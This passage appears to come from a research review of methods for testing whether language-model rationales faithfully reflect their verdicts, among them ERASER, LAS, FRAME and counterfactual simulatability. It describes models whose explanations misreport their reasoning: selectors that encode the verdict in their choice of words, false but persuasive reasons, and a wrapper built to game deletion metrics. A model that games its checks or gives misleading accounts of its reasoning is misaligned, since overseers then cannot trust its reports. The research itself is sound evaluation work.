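A rationale that repeats the whole input would always pass this test. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore measured whether rationales mention a word more often when it changed the verdict. Across 75 models and three datasets, including e-SNLI, larger models within a family scored better. Large models still fail on individual cases. Inserting "greyish" before "building" moved Qwen2.5-72B from near-certain "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", but its rationale did not mention the word.

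In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to edit an input just enough to change their own verdict. On e-SNLI, the success rate rose from 20% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 51% to 94% for Qwen. This test also measures skill at editing, since a model can change its verdict without editing the words that led to the original one.

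In some conditions, Kalyvas and colleagues had the models first name the words behind a verdict and then edit only those words. The edits then usually overlapped more with the words people had highlighted, but they did not consistently change more verdicts. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the overlap rose from 46% to 51%, while the share of edits that changed the verdict fell from 95% to 90%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved on both measures. *ICE* (2026) reports that, for extractive explanations on e-SNLI, agreement with human highlights had essentially no correlation with measured faithfulness.

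Siegel and colleagues also compared base models, which imitated human rationales given in the prompt, with instruction-trained models. The base models scored higher on e-SNLI, and the instruction-trained models scored higher on a set of commonsense questions. Length may explain part of this, because the correlation measure favors short rationales and the human ones in e-SNLI are short. Imitation might also appear faithful because there is one natural way to solve these tasks. A capable model would then use the same evidence as a person, and a human-sounding rationale would match its verdict even if the model weren't reporting its own reasoning. Siegel and colleagues suggest checking this with ambiguous tasks, where there are several plausible routes to an answer.

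## ERASER: deleting the rationale to see whether the verdict moves

When a rationale consists of words from the input, a researcher can delete those words, run the model again and see how far its confidence in the verdict falls. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark built around this test. It scores rationales separately for agreement with people and for faithfulness, so researchers can see how often a rationale does well on one but not the other.

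The benchmark combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Average input length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in Evidence Inference, which uses articles about clinical trials and requires the model to predict whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change some outcome. The others cover film reviews, commonsense questions (CoS-E), claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER), yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ) and reading comprehension (MultiRC). People often mark only enough evidence to justify a label, so DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence for some of the test items.

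### The two deletion scores

Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen label on the full input x, and let r be the rationale. The label stays fixed while the input changes:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r only)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the model should lose confidence without it, and *low* sufficiency, because the model should stay confident when it sees only the rationale. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the model was more confident without the rationale.

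Suppose a moderation model gives "remove" a probability of 0.90 for a post that contains a threat and a slur, and the rationale is the wording of the threat. Deleting the threat lowers the probability to 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.05. Keeping only the threat gives 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.02. The threat is enough for a removal, but the model can reach the same verdict without it, presumably from the slur. Deleting only the slur might also change very little, because the threat would remain. If deleting both lowers the probability to 0.15, the model was using at least one of them, which neither single deletion could show. Low comprehensiveness therefore means that the verdict did not need the rationale, but the model may still have used it.

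The two scores can also disagree about which rationale is better. Suppose the verdict's probability falls to 0.55 when a second rationale for the same removal is deleted, and to 0.50 when only that rationale is kept. Its comprehensiveness (0.35) is better than the first rationale's, but its sufficiency (0.40) is worse. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible in general. They argue that a rationale can be read as claiming either that the verdict depends on certain words or that those words are enough to produce it, and that which claim to test should depend on how the rationale will be used.

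Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. It must state the principal reasons accurately, partly to discourage discrimination. Sufficiency alone would be a weak safeguard. "Low income" could pass a sufficiency test if low income is enough for a refusal, even though the model would have refused this applicant anyway because of a protected characteristic. Comprehensiveness is more relevant to decoupling, since it measures how much the verdict relies on the words in the rationale.

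Many explanation methods give every token an importance score and leave open how many tokens make up the rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results:

(1 / (|B| + 1)) · Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)], for k = 0 to |B|.

B is the set of five bins, rₖ contains the tokens up to bin k, and the k = 0 term stands for deleting nothing. If confidence falls by 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60 at the five steps, the average is 0.98 / 6, or about 0.16. Averaged sufficiency works the same way, with the top tokens kept instead of deleted.

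### Where agreement and faithfulness part

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring tokens for a single trained model on each dataset, so the verdicts were identical and only the rationales differed. *Attention* uses the weights the model places on tokens when it combines them. *LIME* runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. The agreement score is high when the tokens that people marked rank near the top.

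| Dataset | Token scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| | LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| | Random | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| MultiRC | Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| | LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| | Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
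| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On BoolQ, attention matches the human marks far better than LIME, which does no better than random scores, yet LIME has higher comprehensiveness. The difference in comprehensiveness is tiny, and the BoolQ model was poor at its task, so MultiRC is more convincing evidence. Attention again matches the human marks better on MultiRC, but deleting its top tokens affects the model's prediction barely more than deleting random ones. The same split between matching the human marks and affecting the prediction appears on five of the seven datasets.

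On e-SNLI and FEVER, LIME scores highest on both agreement with human rationales and comprehensiveness, so a rationale can look right to people and also influence the verdict. But LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it finds important words by altering the input, as the test does.

### What else a deletion changes

Deleting a post's key words leaves text unlike a normal post. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this problem with the example of a model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To test a rationale, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token. That token never appeared in training, so the model's output, and therefore the rationale's score, depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on design choices.

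Their remedy is to add damaged copies of the training examples, with most tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text. It also lowered many of the deletion scores. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best rationale found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 on a 100-point scale. The method of removal also matters. DeYoung and colleagues cut tokens out, but for models without this training, Hase and colleagues recommend masking them instead. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech, reports both the original scores and "soft" versions that perturb each token according to its weight.

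This complicates any before-and-after comparison, because tuning a model's rationales could change how it handles text with words deleted. Comprehensiveness would then change even if the rationales were as faithful as before.

A model can also earn high scores by detecting when text has been deleted and changing its confidence to match. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to tell apart whole inputs, rationales alone, and inputs with the rationale missing, then wrapped it around an existing model. Whole inputs went to the original model, so its verdicts and rationales were essentially unchanged. When the rationale was missing, the wrapper set the confidence in the verdict to zero, and when only the rationale was present, it set it to one. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose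 from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly chosen words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any method scored without the wrapper. A developer is unlikely to build this by accident, but training a model directly on deletion scores would reward the same behavior.

### Human rationales under the same test

Human rationales may be the standard for quality, but they do not necessarily score well on deletion. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets, four of them from ERASER. For RoBERTa, a pretrained language model and their most accurate classifier, deleting the human rationale lowered confidence by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset.

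Their examples show several causes. In one abusive comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another, so deleting the marked words changed the model's confidence by only 0.001. In an e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man sitting on a couch and the hypothesis says he is lying down. The human rationale marks the right evidence, but the model had not learned that sitting rules out lying down, and it lost almost all of its confidence when given only the marked words. It also lost almost all of its confidence when those words were deleted, so it relied on them but needed other words too.

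Other low or high scores come from the model's default verdict. For a harmless comment, the human rationale was empty because there was no attack to mark. It scored as almost perfectly sufficient, since the model answers "no attack" even when it receives no text. Carton and colleagues correct for this with d, the difference between the model's confidence on the full input and on an empty one. In the notation above, their normalized scores are

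normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / d

normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / d,

both limited to the range from 0 to 1, with higher values better. In the moderation example, suppose the model gives "remove" a probability of 0.80 on an empty post. Then d is 0.10, and the threat scores 0.5 for comprehensiveness and 0.8 for sufficiency. If the empty post gets 0.10 instead, d is 0.80 and the scores are 0.06 and 0.98. The raw numbers are the same in both cases, but in the first the model was going to remove nearly anything. Researchers still use this correction: *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies it to models that classify the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases, beside the judgments of legal experts.

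A model's confidence can also fall without its verdicts getting worse. On MultiRC, RoBERTa's confidence fell by about 0.15 when it saw only the human rationale, yet its accuracy went up. Both ERASER scores also kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, so a small change between two versions of a model may mean nothing.

### Selectors that encode the verdict

A pipeline seems to avoid these problems. One model, the *selector*, picks words from the input, and a second, the *predictor*, sees only those words. DeYoung and colleagues considered such models inherently faithful, though they noted that this assumes the two parts are independent. For these models, they reported only agreement with people.

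ERASER trained one type of pipeline both with and without human rationales. On e-SNLI, training on human rationales raised the rationales' agreement score with human ones from 0.261 to 0.693, while the score for the verdicts hardly moved (0.903 to 0.917). The rationales looked much more human, but nobody measured whether they were still the reason for the verdict, so the comparison leaves this report's question open.

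They might not have been, given Lyu and colleagues' objection that a pipeline's first model can determine the verdict before the second receives any input. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two forms of this hidden decision.

In the first, called a *Trojan explanation*, the selector's choice of words encodes the verdict. For example, the selector might pick words near the start of a post for "remove" and near the end for "keep", and the predictor could learn to use their position and ignore the words themselves. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the selector and predictor train together, the selector can encode the class by selecting at most one feature per input, if there are at least as many features as classes.

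Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether real selections carry such a signal by training a classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one jointly trained pipeline, it guessed the verdict on film reviews correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. For a pipeline whose parts were trained separately, it was right 54% of the time. They note that nothing prevented the predictor from using the positions, but that these results don't prove it did.

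The second form needs no code. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Because "Iran" is linked with negative reviews in the training data, the selector internally classifies the review as negative. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so a selector trained to imitate them learns to pass on "disappointed" instead. It picks that word only when it has already classified the review as negative, so the predictor can reliably infer the verdict from it. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the verdict, even though "Iran" isn't in the rationale. A deletion test on the predictor alone would miss this, because the predictor never receives "Iran". The researcher has to alter the input to the whole pipeline.

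Imitating human rationales could decouple them from the verdict in this way. This is still a thought experiment, but Holvoet (2025) showed in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* that joint training can produce hidden decisions of this general kind. Holvoet used FEVER, where the input is a claim plus a document that supports or refutes it. A model given only the documents got 56% of the test items right, compared with 92% for one given both the documents and the claims, so the claim is essential. Holvoet then penalized the selector for choosing any words from the claim. The best pipeline selected none of them and still got 80% right.

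The information had to come from the selector. A predictor trained separately, on full inputs, scored only 49% on the same selections, one of which was mostly the word "papua" repeated, with "indonesia" and "guinea" mixed in. Some of that gap may arise because the separate predictor had never seen such fragments, but this cannot explain how the original selector and predictor reached 80% without the claim. Some pipelines also learned to pass information this way without any penalty. They selected 2% to 4% of the claim and still got 75% to 77% of the test items right. Results on MultiRC were similar but weaker, since every model did worse on that task.

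Holvoet reduced the problem by training the pipeline to give outputs close to those of the separate predictor. When the selector could choose 10% of the input, the average accuracy gap between the two predictors shrank from 21 points to 8. An outside model is not a complete safeguard, however. Hsia and colleagues examined EVAL-X, a metric that uses an independent evaluator to expose encoded verdicts. They took a model's verdict on a film review and selected the ten words in the review most typical of that verdict. From those words, the evaluator recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the model's own 92.5% for the rationales to pass the test. They passed because they were good evidence for the verdict, even though they contained no information about how the model had reached it.

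Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first decides from the full input, so the selector can no longer influence the verdict. The selector then picks supporting words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same verdict from those words alone. This check guarantees a form of sufficiency, so the threat in the moderation example would pass even though the model would have removed the post without it.

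### Deletion and free text

The rationale "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" relies on a fact that is not in the input, so deleting words from the two sentences cannot test whether the model used that fact.

One way around this is to have the model name the words that mattered. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two versions of the language model Tulu-2 for a verdict and then for the most important word. They replaced that word with "[REDACTED]" and asked for a verdict on the new text in a separate session. In a variant, the model made the replacement. Across three tasks, the verdict changed in only about 10% to 32% of cases.

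That result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because often no single word decides the verdict. On a sentiment task, Doi and colleagues tested every word in turn to find the most influential one. Deleting it changed the verdict in 30% to 34% of cases, compared with 12% to 13% for the word the model had named. The models missed most of the words that mattered, but even perfect choices would have changed the verdict only about a third of the time. *LExT* (2025) allows for verdicts that depend on several words by redacting five, then restoring them one at a time to see which ones the prediction needs. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites an earlier finding that importance scores computed from a model are more faithful than the explanations it gives when prompted.

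*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Doi and colleagues limit the second problem by asking for the word only after the verdict. Free text poses a harder problem, because the test covers only the model's list of words, and a full-sentence rationale for the same verdict might give a different reason.

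Researchers can also delete words from the rationale itself. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model picks the five words in its explanation that mattered most to its answer. The researchers then redact those words, and the model must choose again or reply "insufficient". If it gives the same answer, the model may have worked it out from the question, which is still in the prompt. If it replies "insufficient", the explanation carried information that a reader would need, but the original answer may not have depended on that information.

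Citations make the link between free text and input explicit. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, worked with a model that answers questions about long documents and lists supporting sentences after each statement. Let s be the statement, C the document and E the cited sentences. They add the fall in the statement's log-probability when E is missing to the change when only E remains. The full-document terms cancel, leaving

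reward = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E).

Under the same formula, citing only the threat in the moderation example would score log(0.88 / 0.85), or about 0.03. Citing both the threat and the slur would score about 1.8, if those words alone kept the probability at 0.90. The formula therefore gives a higher score for disclosing both grounds for the verdict. It can also give a higher score for citing too much, so Chuang and colleagues capped citation length and balanced the lengths in their training pairs.

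Preference tuning on this reward raised the average citation score from 73.8 to 77.9. GPT-4o produced that score by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so here a reward based on deletion also improved quality as a reader would see it. The deletion test covers only the cited sentences, not any reasoning that connects them to the statement.

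## Leakage-adjusted simulatability: does the rationale help predict the verdict?

Deleting words from the input cannot test a free-text rationale that relies on outside facts. One alternative is to test whether the rationale helps an observer predict the model's verdict. The observer, called a *simulator*, can be a person or another model. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that the simulator predicts its verdicts correctly.

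Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a score for free-text rationales in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They objected to scoring rationales by their similarity to human ones. If the correct answer is A and the model chooses B, BLEU gives a higher score to a rationale for A, which cannot be the reason the model chose B.

### How the score works

The simulator's accuracy when it reads both the case and the rationale can overstate how much the rationale's reasoning helps. The simulator might have predicted the verdict from the case alone, or the rationale might leak the verdict. For example, "This post should be removed" lets anyone predict a removal but gives no reason for it.

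Hase and colleagues trained T5-Base as a simulator to predict the verdicts of the model under test. During training they randomly hid either the case or the rationale, so that the simulator could later predict from both, from the case alone or from the rationale alone. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on the rationales and did badly when it had only the case, which would have made the rationales look more useful than they were.

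Let s(x, e) be 1 if the simulator predicts the verdict correctly from the case x and the rationale e, and 0 if it does not. Define s(x) and s(e) in the same way for the case alone and the rationale alone. The gain for a single case is

gain = s(x, e) − s(x),

which is 1 if the rationale corrected the simulator, −1 if it misled the simulator, and 0 if it made no difference. A case counts as leaking if s(e) = 1. The *leakage-adjusted simulatability* score, or LAS, averages the gain within each group and then averages the two results:

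LAS = ½ (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in non-leaking cases).

Here is an example with 100 invented cases:

| Cases | Number | Right with the rationale | Right without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 72 | +10 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 8 | 12 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 88 | 84 | +4 points |

The raw gain is +4 points, but LAS is (10 − 20) / 2 = −5. The raw gain is positive because most of the rationales give the verdict away, which helps in predicting it. The rationales that don't leak the verdict are misleading.

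Equal weighting lets a few non-leaking cases change LAS substantially. Each one in the example counts four times as much as a leaking case, so if the simulator got just two more of them right with the rationale, LAS would rise from −5 to 0. Real data can be even less balanced. Hase and colleagues estimate, using the T5 simulator, that human rationales leak about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on e-SNLI, similar to the 2018 test. They do not regard leakage as a fault, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion, but they want to know what else the rationale contributes.

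The leakage test is also approximate. For the question of where there is likely to be more than just a kosher restaurant, the chosen answer is "new york city" and the human rationale is "kosher restaurant is not in new york city." The simulator recovered the answer from this rationale, so the case counted as leaking, even though the rationale seems to argue against that answer.

### Scores for people and for four designs

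Hase and colleagues tested rationales on SNLI and on CoS-E, a dataset that adds human rationales to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They used version 1.0 of CoS-E, which has about 8,600 questions with rationales and three possible answers each. In version 1.1, about 20% of the rationales come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to their questions. The rationales in version 1.0 also vary in quality. Asked when people buy more products, one person chose "economic boom" and gave the reason "being able to use", the text of a wrong answer. That rationale misled the simulator and scored −1.

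They built four designs from T5-Base. Two were joint models. One wrote its rationale from the case alone, and the other wrote a rationale for the verdict it had chosen, like the 2018 e-SNLI model. The other two designs had two stages. One T5 wrote rationales, and another read them together with the case and gave the verdict. The first T5 wrote either a single rationale for the case or, as in NILE, one for each possible answer.

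| Source of the rationales | LAS on SNLI | LAS on CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Joint model, rationale written without the verdict | −15.8 ± 1.8 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| Joint model, rationale written for the verdict | 4.3 ± 4.1 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Two stages, one rationale per case | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Two stages, one rationale per answer | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. For the human rationales, the simulator had to predict the answer that the person was explaining.

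The joint model that wrote its rationales without the verdict as input is the most relevant to decoupling, because only shared weights linked its rationales to its verdicts. Its rationales made the simulator worse at predicting its verdicts, mainly in the non-leaking cases. BLEU scores hardly revealed this, as all four designs scored between 19.4 and 20.9 on SNLI. The size of the effect is uncertain, because when Hase and colleagues retrained everything from two other random starting points, the leakage-adjusted score on SNLI was −5.6 and −4.7 instead of −15.8.

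Giving the rationale writer a verdict to support improved the score in both kinds of design. This is expected if the score measures support for the verdict, because a writer who knows the verdict can argue for it regardless of what caused it.

The score also depends on the simulator. With RoBERTa-Large instead of T5, the human rationales on SNLI scored −1.1 ± 2.7, so they no longer gave a measurable benefit. The design with one rationale per answer still had the highest average, but with a margin of almost ten points.

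### Experts and crowdworkers

To check whether T5 was a reasonable substitute for a person, three of the researchers acted as simulators for 600 cases. They saw the case, the rationale or both, and never saw the same case in more than one form. Their results on leakage matched T5's in 78% of cases (a rank correlation of 0.53), but the correlation for the gain itself was only 0.29. The rationale helped T5 in 159 cases. It helped the researchers in 50 of these and made no difference in 104, often because they could already guess the verdict from the case.

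Hase and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to rate rationales from 1 to 5 on whether they explained why someone had picked an answer. For each of 200 examples per dataset, the workers rated one human rationale and four model-written ones, shown in random order without their sources. They were told to judge support for the answer, not literal truth, and to give low ratings to rationales that only repeated the answer.

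Leakage was the best predictor of these ratings, and LAS did not predict them. In a regression that also included the simulator's other two predictions, leaking rationales were rated 0.21 points higher on CoS-E and 0.27 higher on SNLI. The simulator's success when given both the case and the rationale had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only on SNLI.

A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore reward rationales that make the verdict obvious, with little added reward for anything else that helps a reader understand the decision. Preference tuning could then produce rationales that state their conclusions more clearly, and that readers might find more satisfying, without making the reasons in them more accurate. The effect on ratings was modest, and most human rationales leak anyway, so the result is better evidence of the direction of this effect than of its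 strength. The workers were also explicitly told to penalize bare repetition, and graders without those instructions might reward leakage more.

### A game between a model and its simulator

Instead of using people's ratings, a developer could reward rationales for helping the simulator. Hase and colleagues tried this in what they call a multi-agent game, an early experiment in optimizing rationales apart from verdicts. They trained a joint model and a simulator together. The joint model kept its label loss and its imitation loss, and its rationales also had to minimize

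L_exp = −(1/N) Σ [α log p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | e)].

Here ŷ is the model's verdict, p is the probability that the simulator gives it, and N is the number of cases. The loss falls when the simulator can predict the verdict from the case and the rationale together, and rises when it can predict the verdict from the rationale alone. Suppose α = 0.8, the value used for CoS-E, and the simulator gives the verdict a probability of 0.9 when it has both. The loss is about 0.06 if the rationale alone also yields 0.9, but about −0.10 if it yields 0.4, so the model gets a lower loss by writing the less revealing rationale.

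Hase and colleagues applied this loss only to the rationales. They did not train the verdicts to match the simulator's predictions, though the loss could still shift the verdicts through the shared weights. In the main version of the game, L_exp made up 50% of the total loss, the label loss 35% and the imitation loss 15%.

Gradients cannot pass directly through a choice of words, so the researchers tried two workarounds. One replaced each word choice with a smooth approximation when calculating the weight updates. The other used reinforcement learning, which was unstable and in one setting lowered LAS on CoS-E from −1.3 to −9.2.

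The smooth approximation reduced leakage. For the joint model that wrote rationales for its verdicts, leakage on CoS-E fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but that rise was not statistically significant. Of the four changes in LAS across two joint designs and two datasets, the only significant one was on SNLI, where the model that wrote rationales without being given its verdict improved from −15.8 to −10.1. Its score was still negative, meaning its rationales still misled the simulator. BLEU fell in all four settings. Label accuracy did not change significantly, although the largest drop was 3.4 points. These results may be slightly too favorable, since the researchers also used LAS to choose α and select the final models.

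The game shows that a developer can change what rationales reveal without a clear change in accuracy. Whether the rationales became more or less faithful is unknown, because nobody tested which parts of the input drove the verdicts before or after the game.

### A false reason can score well

LAS could not have answered that question. In the earlier example, models A and B both cite the threat, although model A reacts to the slur. If the threat is veiled, the simulator might predict "keep" from the post alone. The rationale would then point out the threat, the simulator would change its prediction to "remove", and both models would get a gain of 1.

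A truthful rationale can even score lower. The simulator learns from the verdicts of the model under test, so with enough examples from model A, it may learn that the slur leads to removal. It would then predict the removal without any rationale, so a truthful rationale that named the slur would score 0.

A rationale can help predict the verdict even when it is false. In one CoS-E example, John finds his old water hose near his car, and the question is where he found it. The two-stage model with one rationale per answer explained that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." This is plainly false, but it supports "garage", and its gain was 1 with the T5 simulator.

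That design had the highest LAS of the four, close to the scores for human rationales. But Kumar and Talukdar had found in experiments with NILE that the deciding model in such a system can ignore the content of the rationales. LAS would not reveal this, because the simulator never tests how the deciding model uses them. LAS is better suited to measuring how well a rationale supports a verdict, and later work on joint T5 models used a similar simulation-based score to measure rationale quality.

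### FRAME: testing the tests

Even as measures of support, such scores can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues designed FRAME to test scores for rationale–label consistency. It uses an artificial rationale that simply states the model's verdict, such as "remove", and sets out three axioms:

1. A good score should be highest for this rationale, since nothing is more consistent with a verdict than the verdict itself.
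2. The score should stay the same when someone rewords the rationale, and change when someone alters its meaning.
3. The score for this rationale should not depend on how good the model is at its task, because "remove" matches the verdict "remove" whether or not the removal was correct.

For the third axiom, Chan and colleagues varied the model's size, the amount of training data and the share of wrong labels in it. They also compared cases the model got right with cases it got wrong.

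The researchers tested four scores on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. Three of the scores used simulators pretrained on large amounts of general text, and none of these three satisfied all three axioms. A pretrained simulator already has knowledge it can use in the task, which makes it hard to isolate what the rationale adds. One of the three scores closely resembled LAS without the leakage adjustment. On e-SNLI, giving its simulator the verdict raised accuracy by only 9 points, and the score differed by 33 points between the model's right and wrong verdicts. When the researchers trained the simulators from scratch, the gain was 55 points and the difference was 2.

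Simulators trained from scratch were better in some ways, but on both versions of CoS-E they responded much less strongly to changes in a rationale's meaning than a pretrained simulator that had learned from the correct labels. They also lack general knowledge, which makes them less likely to reason like the model under test.

Chan and colleagues ran a small version of the first test with five human annotators. Because people cannot forget what they know, the researchers shifted every letter in 50 CoS-E questions by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", and the annotators had to learn the patterns from examples. Seeing the verdict raised their accuracy by 72 points on these questions, compared with 52 points on the same questions in ordinary English.

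The failure on the third axiom could distort a before-and-after comparison. If tuning the rationales also changes how often the model is right, a score based on a pretrained simulator could change even if the rationales support the verdicts as well as before.

A score could satisfy all three axioms and still not measure faithfulness. Chan and colleagues point out that the ideal rationale in their tests reveals almost nothing about how a model reasons. The model under test could predict its own verdicts perfectly without a rationale, so the simulator has to be a different model, and the method assumes that the two reason alike. Chan and colleagues conclude that research on rationales should move beyond consistency. Their first axiom also conflicts with LAS, since it gives the highest score to rationales that only leak the verdict.

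### Predicting verdicts on other cases

LAS has its blind spot because the simulator predicts the same verdict that the rationale was written to support. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to predict the model's answers to *other* questions, to measure what they call *counterfactual simulatability*. In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly is *not* hard to find there. The rationale was sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about the model's other answers.

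This approach can distinguish model A from model B. Their shared rationale implies that the post should be removed even without the slur, and only model B would still remove it. Leakage is also less of a problem, because the verdict on the original post does not determine the verdict on the edited one.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions for each rationale. People then judged whether the original question, answer and rationale together implied an answer to each new question, using common sense to fill gaps. The researchers dropped questions with no implied answer and calculated

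precision = matching answers / questions with an implied answer.

If a rationale implies an answer to eight of ten new questions and the model gives that answer to six of them, precision is 75%. A second measure, *generality*, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions that a rationale covers. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions. More general rationales were neither more nor less precise.

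The experiments covered StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of factual reasoning, and a task where the model picks the reply that people preferred. On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. On the preference task, which used GPT-4 in place of human simulators, it was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. Writing the rationale before or after the answer made no clear difference. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect rationales that argue for a different verdict from the model's own.

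People also rated the rationales' plausibility, based on factual accuracy and logic. Among four rationales for the same question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, or 0.021 by rank). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388, so noise in the ratings does not explain this result. Chen and colleagues warn that training on human approval may therefore fail to make rationales more precise.

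That is weaker than saying it would make them less precise. If plausibility and precision are unrelated, a grader who prefers plausible rationales does not select against precise ones either, at least when tuning is light. The correlation also comes from existing rationales by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and heavy tuning could produce kinds of text that were rare among them.

Precision can understate or overstate how closely a model follows its rationale. A model might explain that omnivores can use chopsticks and then say that pigs can't, because it wrongly believes that pigs are not omnivores. Its answer follows its rationale but counts as a mismatch. A reader might also have predicted many of the matching answers without the rationale, and Chen and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for this. They also suggested training models directly on the score, an approach that *Counterfactual Simulation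 Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) later applied to reasoning text.

### Later results with a baseline

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, returned to StrategyQA and compared predictions made with and without the rationale. Rationales improved predictions by both people and model simulators. The average gain was about 30 points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one, which could predict more of the answers unaided. The gains also varied with how the researchers altered the questions, so a fair comparison of two versions of a model requires the same simulator and the same questions.

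Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted each verdict on the second case, with and without the rationale for the first. Because a high baseline leaves little room to improve, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the rationale achieves:

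normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Qwen 3 32B, prediction accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, a normalized gain of about 36%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. Still, in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the rationale. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a self-driving car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

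A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the model reported its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each rationale with one written for the same verdict by a model from another family. That model had no access to the original model's computation, but the replacement rationales still produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own rationales and 31.7% with the replacements.

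The remaining difference was statistically significant in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit came from having any competent argument for the verdict, perhaps because capable models tend to use the same evidence, such as a patient's chest pain. Part of the LAS blind spot therefore remains even when the simulator has to predict a different case. After tuning, the score could rise because the rationales had become better arguments rather than better self-reports. Repeating the test with borrowed rationales before and after tuning would help to separate the two.

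Mayne and colleagues also followed the score through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints. The score rose overall during post-training, which includes imitation of good responses, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but further imitation training lowered it for the version without extended reasoning. The overall rise counts against the idea that preference tuning always makes rationales less informative. But these stages trained the models' responses in general and did not reward rationales separately from verdicts, and the result covers only one model family.

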